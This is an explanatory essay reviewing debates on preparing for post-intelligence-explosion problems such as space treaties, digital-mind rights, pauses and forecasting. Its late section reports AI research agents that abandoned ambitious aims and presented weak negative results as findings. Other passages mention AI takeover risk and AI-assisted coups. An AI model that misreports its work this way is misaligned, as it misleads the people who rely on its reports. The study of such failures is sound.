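Sometimes people could postpone a problem instead of solving it. If countries agreed that nobody would send probes beyond the Solar System for now, later AI advisers would have time to work out how to share the stars. Postponing a decision requires far less knowledge than making it well, so this may be the most promising kind of early work on distant problems.

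A problem that arrives early isn't necessarily solvable, though. Defending against coups looks fairly tractable because constitutions and armies already contain many safeguards against them. Nobody has comparable methods for protecting public debate from AI that can argue for any position.

### Precedents and terms of office

Governments are now setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons. If those rules are lax, countries may later build much larger drone armies. A superintelligent adviser could still recommend limits, but governments would already own the drones by then.

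Early law on digital minds could have a similar effect. If courts treat AI systems as ordinary software from the start, the owners will have money and precedent on their side by the time anyone proposes protections. MacAskill suggested to 80,000 Hours that legislators could instead adopt a framework that expires after two decades, and then start again. This would reduce the harm from a bad first attempt. But if a century of progress takes a decade, the framework would stay in force through two centuries' worth of progress, so it would probably need to expire much sooner.

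In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought countries were likely to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, a forecast they based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. This may be too optimistic. The UN's committee on outer space has a working group on space resources whose plan runs until 2027, but its task is to recommend principles, not to write a treaty. Principles can still set a precedent. But if a binding treaty is many years away, there is less reason to hurry to work out what it should contain, and there will be no chance to add a clause about other star systems until then.

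Terms of office cause a different kind of delay. The next US president will take office in January 2029 and serve until January 2033. If an intelligence explosion began in 2030, voters would have chosen the president before it started, perhaps without thinking about AI. A superintelligent adviser could identify someone who would do the job better but couldn't bring the next election forward. Company heads typically serve for similar periods, and boards can take months or years to replace them. People who want responsible leaders during the explosion therefore have to put them in place beforehand.

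New institutions and treaties also take years, and so does teaching the people who run them what they need to know. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would provide nearly enough time. Congress would also have to agree to do it, which could take too long.

### A bargain between rivals who don't know who will win

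MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the United States and China could, in principle, agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

On average, the two options give a country the same amount:

- guarantee: 100% × 20% = 20%
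- gamble: 20% × 100% + 80% × 0% = 20%

A government that cared only about the average outcome would be indifferent between them, and might race to avoid the trouble of negotiating. It would prefer the guarantee only if it were averse to risk or got diminishing returns from resources, so that the first 20% was worth more to it than the last 20%.

Most people get diminishing returns from money. MacAskill cited standard estimates that an American with $60,000 a year is two-thirds of the way to the best life money can buy, while one with $2 million a year is just over 90% of the way. The second person's income is 33 times higher, but the extra money adds only about a quarter of the possible benefit.

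A simple model shows how much room this leaves for a deal. Suppose the value of a share is its square root:

- value of a guaranteed 20% = √0.2 ≈ 0.45
- value of a 20% chance of everything = 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

The guarantee is now worth more than twice as much as the gamble. A country with a 20% chance of winning would accept any share above 4%, because √0.04 is 0.2. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would accept any share above 64%. So both would prefer a deal to a race if the weaker country received anything between 4% and 36%.

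The room for a deal disappears if both sides are overconfident. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, so no deal can satisfy both. The room also shrinks if one side is nearly certain to win. A country with a 99% chance would give up at most about 2%. MacAskill thinks nobody should be that sure of who will be ahead when countries start to claim resources in space.

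Governments may not value resources the way people value income. A ruler who wants to spread an ideology to as many star systems as possible may care about the last one as much as the first. A government might also regard a 20% share as nearly worthless if its rival could use the other 80% to take it away. But a race could also end in a war that leaves nothing for anybody. If the chance of that is 10%, a 20% chance of winning falls to 18%, and even a government that cares only about the average outcome should prefer a guaranteed 20%.

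Countries with no chance of winning have little to bargain with. Wiblin pointed out that the leading contenders would have no reason to include Indonesia. MacAskill accepted that they might not include it, but thought that a split between a few powers would still be better than one country or company taking everything.

### Keeping the promise afterwards

Suppose the two countries agree to an 80–20 split and the stronger one wins. To keep its promise, it must give a fifth of everything to a rival that may be too weak to enforce the deal. If the weaker country wins, it must hand over four-fifths. Both can foresee this when they negotiate, so neither has much reason to give up anything in return for a promise that the winner will probably break.

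MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share, and that making a promise to share credible is "very challenging". They hope AI will help. For example, two countries might build automated armies that cannot break a treaty, and let each other verify this. But they would have to agree before either had pulled clearly ahead, and by then the technology may not work or have both governments' trust.

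Wiblin raised a similar objection with MacAskill about space, suspecting that a country far enough ahead would be overwhelmingly tempted to take everything, whatever it had signed. MacAskill replied that a clear agreement would make it easier for other countries to unite against the leader, and that voters in a democracy might object to breaking it. He also noted that the United States did not use its nuclear advantage to seek world domination after the Second World War. Wiblin answered that this would have taken far more violence than claiming empty space, and MacAskill agreed. A country unwilling to fight a terrible war might still choose to dominate everyone if it could do so without fighting. MacAskill did not claim to have great answers to this problem.

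Making the winner dependent on others might help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. A winner that needed its partners' chips would have a reason to keep its promises to them, at least until it could make its own chips. But this would not help China, the rival in their main example.

The reasoning is more promising within a single country. Nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, because nobody knows who would be in that group. Once it is clear who could gain, those people will resist any restrictions. But a legislature could act before then, for instance by requiring that military AI systems refuse to help with a coup. Unlike the deal between rivals, this rule could take effect at once, while there are still courts to enforce it.

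### What they would do now

Even nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, which MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave until later, are hard to set aside completely. Nanotechnology could produce new weapons, and a regime that could reshape preferences might make its values permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prepare for both dangers.

They put most weight on improving decisions in general, since hardly anybody in 1925 could have foreseen the next century's problems well enough to prepare for each one. Their suggestions include:

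- building AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and teach politicians what they need to know
- changing procurement and confidentiality rules so that civil servants can use the best AI
- agreeing in advance what will count as the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers
- settling how AI should behave in a crisis, for example how sure it must be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses
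- forming a union of AI researchers who refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, while those companies still need them

They would also like to slow the explosion down, for example by requiring safety tests before release. Another of their proposals is to start it sooner, because if developers make the easy software improvements now, there will be less room for a sudden leap later. This might spread the change over more years, but it would also leave less time for the other preparations. An explosion that began in early 2028 instead of 2030 would start before voters had chosen the next president.

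MacAskill and Moorhouse consider giving digital minds rights to own property, make contracts and sue. A few rights could make a takeover less attractive to AI systems, much as a country might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. But they don't want to grant as many rights as possible, because some would make a takeover easier. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that developers should train AI systems to be at least as risk-averse as people. If such a system also received wages, it would have little to gain from gambling on taking everything.

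Some rights for digital minds would have no close human equivalent. Since a company could revive a deleted mind from a saved copy, a right to leave an intolerable situation might have to include a ban on reloading the copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum standards for any sentient digital minds people create, such as the ability to describe their own interests accurately and to refuse a task for good reason.

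They would restrict claims on resources in space through bans, a requirement for UN approval or widely shared norms. These rules need not take effect until an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. They add that few people work on space governance, so only a small community of experts may need convincing that AI could soon make these questions practical.

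### How much of this is research

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked MacAskill whether people should simply hand all these problems to advanced AI as early as possible. MacAskill agreed this was one of the main things to try. He thought the best solution to many of the problems would involve AI, and worried mainly that companies would spend their computing power on improving AI rather than on questions such as space governance. But he said the strategy fails when a problem arises, or the chance to act on it ends, before AI can help.

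Neither exception is necessarily a reason to do more research. Choosing a better president before 2030 takes campaigning and votes, and changing procurement rules takes willing officials. The basic idea of the bargain between rivals is simple, but it still needs a means of enforcement and two governments that want it. Research could help with enforcement, but persuading the governments takes diplomacy.

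Precedents are a better reason for research, because negotiators need a text and somebody has to work out what it should contain. But that research has to be done before governments settle the rules. A careful proposal on autonomous weapons that appears a year later will probably achieve very little.

Digital minds are a harder case. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the most important work now is to find out which rights would be desirable. But in the interview, MacAskill said he worried mainly that people "won't care", not that they won't know what to do. Like Dickens, he pointed to farmed animals, whose suffering people choose not to look into. If he is right, finding the correct list of rights will matter less than building support for any rights at all. He also thought that too much work had gone into whether AI systems are conscious, which he doesn't expect anyone to settle in time.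 He would rather study what to do while nobody knows, a question whose answer a legislature could use.

MacAskill is optimistic about early research partly because of how early work on alignment turned out. In 2012 and 2013 he took part in seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found them frustrating, because he thought such speculative work would have little effect. He now thinks he was wrong, since the ideas went on to shape much of the public discussion of AI. This is good evidence that early theoretical work can gain influence, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems, because alignment remained unsolved when he said this, and people more easily remember the early ideas that caught on than the ones that didn't.

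How much of this work is worth doing also depends on the chance that misaligned AI takes over first. MacAskill puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%. Other things being equal, someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 70% should value the work about a third as much as someone who puts it at 10%, because it matters in 30% of cases instead of 90%. That is a large reduction but not a reason to abandon the work, and MacAskill says some people with estimates around 70% support the agenda.

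### The cost if no explosion comes

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but they admit that it might never happen. They argue that much of the preparation would cost little in that case, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the kitchen is on fire. Insurance has a premium, however, and whether it is worth paying depends on the odds. A measure that costs the same whatever happens is worthwhile if:

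probability of an explosion > cost of the measure ÷ benefit if an explosion comes

Suppose a measure takes 1 unit of resources and would bring a benefit worth 20 units if an explosion happens. It is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of an explosion is above 5%. If it takes 8 units, the chance has to be above 40%, and many sceptics will reject it.

Some of the proposals have few drawbacks by this standard. Civil servants who can use good AI tools will benefit from them even if progress slows tomorrow. Rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches a certain size require little beyond the effort of negotiating them. But an outright ban on using space resources could block an ordinary mining industry for decades, and compulsory tests would delay useful products. Property rights for AI systems might let companies avoid paying for harm by acting through systems that own almost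 nothing.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against preparing for an explosion. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be ordinary. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, for example, would concentrate power. They would rather make society more resilient to whatever harms occur.

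The two sides disagree more about the forecast than about what to do first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties to have access to advanced AI, and they prefer measures that would be useful across many possible futures. The disagreement matters most for decisions about slowing AI down and granting rights that would be hard to withdraw. Narayanan and Kapoor could support training officials or improving government hiring without believing in an explosion, so the disagreement matters much less for those measures.

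Dormant rules could be a good compromise only if somebody can recognise when to activate them. If the trigger is AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, most of the evidence will be inside the companies that the rules would restrict. When METR estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. A vague trigger could also activate the rules during an ordinary burst of progress, burdening countries with restrictions when there is no explosion, or activate them so late that the leading country no longer has to obey them.

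## The view that direct research will not solve these problems in time

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the shortage of time as a reason to start work on post-explosion problems now, but Michael Dickens thinks there is too little time for research on them to succeed. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (November 2025), he argues that if AI transforms the world within ten years, the people now writing research agendas on digital minds or animal welfare will not finish in time. He wants them to look for other ways to make it more likely that somebody solves these problems.

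### Three grounds for pessimism

Two of his reasons, the lack of feedback and philosophy's slow progress over 300 years, apply to each problem on its own. They lead him to expect no meaningful progress in the next ten years. His third reason is that there are several problems, failing at even one could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one.

Some invented numbers show how much the third ground matters. Suppose there are five independent problems, and people have a 30% chance of solving each in time:

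- chance of solving at least one = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%
- chance of solving all five = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

Researchers would probably solve at least one of the five problems, but the chance of solving them all would be only about one in 400. Doubling the chance of success on one problem would raise this overall chance to about 0.5%. Doubling the chance of success on each of the five would raise it to nearly 8%, which is why Dickens prefers approaches that help with every problem.

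The problems are probably not independent, though. A government that takes good advice about digital minds is more likely to take good advice about space. If the five problems were always either all solved or all left unsolved, the chance of solving all five would be 30%.

It also matters whether one failure would spoil everything, as a permanent dictatorship probably would but a poor rule on asteroid mining probably wouldn't. If each failure removed only a fifth of the future's value, people could expect to keep 30% of it, and doubling the chance of solving one problem would add six percentage points whether or not the others were solved. Ordinary research on a single problem would then look much more worthwhile.

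The comparison with philosophy is also less discouraging than it sounds. Nobody in the past 300 years has settled which religion, if any, is true, but many countries have worked out how people who disagree about it can live together. Likewise, a rule for treating digital minds might not need a theory of consciousness. Slow progress could also reflect a lack of effort. A LessWrong commenter pointed out to Dickens that several companies and governments could each hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, and that none had. But hiring them would help only if somebody could tell which of their answers were right.

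### Dickens's four alternatives

The most modest alternative is to research what to research, as Dickens's essay does. He thinks this soon stops being useful, because at some point people have to choose a strategy and carry it out.

He would prefer to pause development of the most advanced AI until people know how to solve both alignment and these other problems. He admits that a worldwide pause is hard to achieve and that a partial one may be worse than none. In one respect, he finds the case for a pause stronger for these problems than for alignment, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the rest. He makes an exception for Anthropic, which he credits with a weak effort on a few of them, such as AI welfare. He finds the case weaker in another respect, because most people don't care about AI welfare or the suffering of wild animals. They might waste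 the extra time, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than they would.

Developers could also build human-level AI, stop there, and use it to work on the problems before anyone builds superintelligence. This plan still needs a pause just before the intelligence explosion, so Dickens concludes that its supporters should be working toward one now. Without a pause, all the work has to be done after AI greatly speeds up research but before it controls the future. He thinks that would be enough time only if the problems are much easier than they look, partly because he expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research.

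Dickens adds that this plan does nothing about misalignment or misuse, since it works only if the human-level AI is already safe. The commenter calebp disagrees, arguing that stopping at human-level AI would probably reduce the risk, because people have much better evidence that they can control human-level AI than that they can control superintelligence.

Dickens's last alternative is to steer superintelligence towards solving philosophy and acting on the answers. As far as he knows, nobody works on this full-time, and AI companies would have to adopt the researchers' results. Training AI on work that nobody can grade is also hard. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but Dickens doubts that they can tell whether Kant was better than Hume.

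He ends up favouring a pause because he doubts the other options even more. That may be right for the world as a whole, but it doesn't settle what any one person should do. A reader called Tax Geek, who researches inequality and concentrated power, also wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about. Tax Geek could, however, think of actions that might reduce the concentration of power.

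### How long a pause would help

Nick Bostrom favours a much shorter pause than Dickens does. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his basic model they have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 years. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

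Suppose that chance starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 10 percentage points, the second by 5 and the third by 2.5. Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date is about two and a half years away.

A more detailed version of this argument holds that safety research advances fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming fully general AI, because they can then study that system directly. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly to that stage and, in many cases, pausing there for some months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempted national security, AI development could move into the military.

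The model estimates extinction risk and leaves out digital minds with moral status, so its recommended delays don't apply directly to post-explosion problems. A few months might be enough to check whether a finished system would help with a coup, and to retrain it if so, but would not be enough to negotiate a treaty about other star systems. Having the finished system to study would also help less with the treaty.

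Dickens's own comparison with philosophy also counts against relying on a pause. If 300 years have brought so little progress, another ten years probably won't bring enough unless something makes the thinkers better, which AI might do. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite ban on advanced AI, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

Even a short delay could be valuable. If delay has the diminishing returns common in research, each doubling of the explosion's length brings the same gain. Stretching it from six months to a year would then be worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to arrange.

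But the returns to delay are different if people must solve every problem. Suppose they have a 50% chance of solving each one without delay, and each decade of delay halves the chance of failure. With a single problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 12.5. With four independent problems, the chance of solving them all rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. People who think one failure ruins everything therefore have more reason to want a long pause than people who think the losses add up.

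### Problems that leaders can't see

Leaders will delay AI because of a problem only if they know about it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough to see that it is unsolved. They are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, until somebody solves such a problem. They may well go ahead if the problem is illegible, meaning that it is obscure or lies in a common blind spot. Most problems fall between the two.

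Dai concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm. Suppose a company won't release a system until it is sure the system won't help anyone build weapons, but its leaders have never considered whether the system might be a digital mind. Solving the weapons problem leads to an earlier release, which leaves less time to consider digital minds. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. If a researcher persuades the leaders to take digital minds seriously, they may delay the release until they have dealt with both problems.

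This assumes that leaders will wait once they understand a problem. One reader doubted that, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead regardless, helping them understand problems achieves less, but solving the problems they already understand also does less harm.

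Dai has spent years trying to explain neglected problems. The list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the danger that AI systems will coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated. Dai struggled not to feel somewhat hopeless about explaining all of these problems to the right people, and hoped that future AI advisers might understand them instead.

One reader of Dickens's essay used "illegible" for problems on which nobody can measure progress, but that is different from leaders failing to recognize a problem. Leaders can easily understand that countries have no agreement on who owns other star systems, even though nobody can measure how close a draft agreement is to being fair. Conversely, researchers could measure how often an AI adviser flatters the leaders who use it, while those leaders noticed nothing wrong.

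The same reader argued that most of the problems on Dickens's list are ordinary governance problems, apart from moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. Getting AI systems to take animals into account, for example, depends largely on who sets the rules. This is a good answer to the first two grounds for pessimism. People who want to prevent AI-assisted coups can see whether a legislature has passed a ban and whether military contracts include it. They still won't know whether the ban would stop a coup until somebody attempts one, and Dickens could reply that his third ground applies to governance problems too.

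### Substitutes for feedback

People who can't wait for the final outcome can look for earlier evidence that their work is on the right track. They have at least four ways to do so:

- Small precursors of the problem. If a city lets AI handle most of its permits, researchers can see within a year or two whether the remaining officials still catch unlawful orders.
- Exercises. Officials can act out the first week of an intelligence explosion, much as armed forces play war games, and may discover that two agencies each expect the other to stop a dangerous training run.
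- Forecasts that resolve early. Someone who thinks AI will concentrate power over twenty years can write down what should have happened after two.
- Adversarial review. People who disagree can settle in advance what evidence would change their minds, and by how much.

Evidence from cities, exercises and short-term forecasts could mislead. A national government may not fail in the way a city does. Bostrom points out a similar limit in safety research, where people can study only precursors until the real system exists and don't yet know which designs will matter. An exercise reflects its designers' assumptions, and a wrong theory can produce a correct two-year forecast.

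For the most philosophical questions, adversarial review may be the only substitute. It can, for example, expose a contradiction in a theory of what people owe to digital minds. But philosophers have criticised one another for far longer than 300 years without agreeing on such questions, so review alone probably won't be enough.

### The record of long-range forecasting

Early forecasts are a useful guide only if the people or fields that do well on them also do well on longer-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, some of them specialists in the subject and others well-educated generalists.

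In each year, the forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. They spent about a minute on each country.

The score for each forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who said 90% would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. Always saying 50% would earn 0.25, and lower scores are better. Across all three periods, the results were:

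| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: share of forecasts above 50% that were false alarms | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: share of forecasts above 50% that were false alarms | 24% | 27% |

On both topics, the specialists beat a formula that gave every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. But they beat the generalists only on nuclear weapons, where errors also grew more slowly as forecasts reached further ahead. Errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast. This pattern suggests that early results can help show which fields deserve trust, although two topics are too few to establish a rule.

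Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were specialists. The study deliberately used things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Over 25 years, only 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change, whereas much less would stay the same during an intelligence explosion.

The 1997 forecasts about nuclear war are closer to the problem of preparing for something unprecedented. On average, the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such war happened, and would have scored worse if one had. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between them.

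People who make bolder predictions have done much worse. Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, checked old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of them did not get an overall score because their predictions were too vague, too distant or too few. Of the three who did, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. An admirer had scored the same list of Kurzweil's predictions at 86%.

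Kurzweil often went wrong by assuming that growth would keep accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. In the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years every year. The case for an intelligence explosion also relies on extrapolating rapid growth, so his errors are a reason to check its figures carefully.

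According to Luu, the better predictors, such as Microsoft's early leaders, knew their subjects in depth and tended to learn from their mistakes. But Luu chose them from memory, and people tend to remember the predictors who were right.

On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky judged past futurists less harshly. He thought they were fallible but not guessing blindly, though he admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a good record. A forecaster with a low score can still have some skill. Someone who makes ten predictions that each had a 1% chance of coming true, and gets one right, has done ten times better than chance despite being wrong 90% of the time.

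Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why reviews of past forecasts settle so little. Optimists and pessimists each list the old forecasts that support their view. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and the data needed to check others may no longer exist. Well-designed experiments would avoid these faults but would take at least ten years to produce results, so research on long-range forecasting has the same feedback problem as the work it is supposed to assess.

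These studies also measure prediction, and some preparation needs very little of it. A town can build a fire station without knowing which house will burn, and a ban on AI-assisted coups could be useful whoever attempts one. A property regime for other star systems depends more on prediction, because whoever designs it has to guess what settlers will want, what they will be able to do and who will be strong enough to stop them. The poor record of bold predictions counts much more heavily against that kind of work.

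## Will AI help arrive in time, and can work now bring it forward?

Lizka, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar recommend leaving most late questions alone because they expect AI to do far more work on them before anybody needs the answers. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that nobody can be sure which questions AI will reach in time, and that this considerably weakens their conclusion.

### Ord's discount

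If people knew that a topic would receive more than 100 times as much work later, Ord would agree that they should leave it. But suppose the chance of that is only 50%, and otherwise AI adds hardly any work. The explosion might happen inside a company that doesn't study the topic, AI might be slow to learn the kind of thinking it requires, or people might need the answer sooner than they expected. In those cases work done now keeps its full value, compared with less than 1% of it if AI swamps the topic. If p is the chance of swamping:

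share of value kept ≈ 1 − p

So work now keeps about half its value when p is 50% and about a tenth when p is 90%.

Even if work on a late topic loses half its value, that often won't change what somebody should do. The value of one person's work varies enormously between topics, so their best project on a late topic can easily be more than twice as good as their best project on an early one. This might be true for an experienced space lawyer. Ord concludes that timing should be one factor in choosing a topic but shouldn't rule any topic out.

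He also worked out what this implies for a whole field. Suppose each doubling of the total work on a topic brings the same amount of progress. The progress from one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total so far. Since the work matters only if AI doesn't swamp it, the expected value of one more unit is proportional to:

importance × (1 − p) ÷ x

The best division of effort makes this value equal for every topic, because otherwise moving someone from a topic where it is lower to one where it is higher would be an improvement. For equally important topics, x should therefore be proportional to 1 − p.

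Suppose 100 people are to be divided between two equally important topics, one with a 10% chance of swamping and the other with a 90% chance. The chances of avoiding swamping are 0.9 and 0.1, so 90 people should work on the first topic and 10 on the second. An extra person would then add the same amount to either (0.9 ÷ 90 = 0.1 ÷ 10). With 50 people on each, an extra person would do nine times as much good on the first.

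Ten people in a hundred is probably more than the small first attempt Lizka and her co-authors recommend for questions that can wait. The number rises if the late topic matters more. If it is nine times as important, the two topics should get 50 people each, even though AI will probably do the work on the late topic anyway. Somebody who thinks most of the future's value depends on how people settle other star systems could use this reasoning to defend a lot of early work on space.

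The formula assigns some work to every topic because the returns it assumes make the first hours on a new topic extremely valuable. But if people's first attempts at a topic are mostly confused, the right amount of early work might be none.

Ord wasn't sure how best to relax his assumption that AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or almost none. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the help can also be moderate. People do 10 units of work now, and AI later does 0, 10 or 1,000 units. Compared with a world without later work, one more unit now keeps this much of its value:

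| Later AI work | Probability | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 30% | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |
| 10 units | 30% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| 1,000 units | 40% | 10 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1% |

The average is about 45%. Counting only the 40% chance of swamping would give 60%, so even moderate help reduces the value of starting early.

### Cotton-Barratt's reply

Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the best way to think about the problem. If work on a late topic matters mainly when AI help doesn't arrive, people should design the work for that situation. For a treaty on other star systems, this might mean a short text that ordinary diplomats could apply without advice, instead of an elaborate theory for AI advisers to refine.

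It also matters how much good the work does if AI help doesn't arrive in time. Cotton-Barratt thinks that worlds without timely AI help look considerably worse, but a worse world isn't necessarily easier to improve. A government without good advisers might badly need a proposal written in 2027, or it might be too overwhelmed to read it. A topic with a 90% chance of swamping keeps 30% of its value if work does three times as much good in such worlds as Ord's simple calculation assumes, and about 3% if it does a third as much. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which was closer to the truth.

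He pointed out that people may also be able to make timely help more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of AI help before a government has to make a decision. With help it has an 80% chance of deciding well, and without help 40%. Then:

- raising the chance of timely help by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to the chance of a good decision
- writing a proposal that raises the chance of success without help from 40% to 41% adds 0.5 points

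The proposal is slightly better for this one decision. But the same AI help might improve five decisions, and bringing it forward would then do four times as much good in total as the proposal.

Cotton-Barratt disagreed with Ord's claim that a 90% chance of swamping was hard to reach. He thinks that in an explosion, something useful that is barely possible at first soon becomes very easy, and that by then it is more than 90% likely that somebody will have done it, even if people don't do every useful thing as soon as AI makes it possible. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have predicted that humanity would get much better at thinking about space strategy before anybody went to the Moon.

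Ord accepted the point about designing work for worlds without AI help. He thought a researcher can do this fairly easily once a project has begun, by imagining that no good AI advice will come, but that it is harder when choosing between projects. He also agreed that trying to make timely help more likely could be very important. He still thought people could be 90% confident of timely help on only a few topics, because too many things can go wrong. People outside the AI companies might lack the tools. They might also need the analysis early, because new ideas take time to spread. And AI might become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

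Even if each of these three problems has only a 10% chance of spoiling the help, and they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 73%. For that chance to reach 90%, each problem's probability would have to be about 3.5%. The problems are probably not independent, which makes the total risk somewhat smaller, but Ord seems right that 90% is a demanding standard.

The Moon comparison works best for problems that can't arise without very advanced technology. Nobody will send settlers to distant galaxies before humanity has learned an enormous amount, so there will probably be good advisers by then. But a coup needs only obedient AI and an ambitious leader, and a country could use existing rockets to keep its rivals out of orbit. For those problems, even 50% may be too high.

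### How well AI did research in 2026

By 2026, companies had good evidence that AI could do much of the engineering in AI research. Advising on post-explosion problems also requires choosing a question, noticing when an approach has failed and deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities directly.

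One test used the central questions of two machine-learning papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, tried to answer each question and write its own paper. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for experiments and full use of the web, but it couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper on it.

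The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without help. Both papers clearly failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents first proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but gave up on them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They spent less than half their budget for running the model and finished with hours to spare, although their papers hadn't met their own standard.

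The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, as instructed. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that AI may become a useful critic of research on digital minds or space law before it can do such research well, and people could use it as a critic now.

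A test of two papers can't show how often AI would fail, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and one of his co-authors, Arvind Narayanan, had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the world slowly. But they published the graders' reviews so others could check their conclusions. When they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

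Blind reviewers have rated AI research more favorably. One of three papers by a system called the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and another system, Zochi, got a paper into a major language-research conference with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount these results: developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

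The AI companies' own figures also show AI doing more of the execution than the planning. In September, OpenAI announced it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

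Anthropic published its own index in the same month. It uses a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

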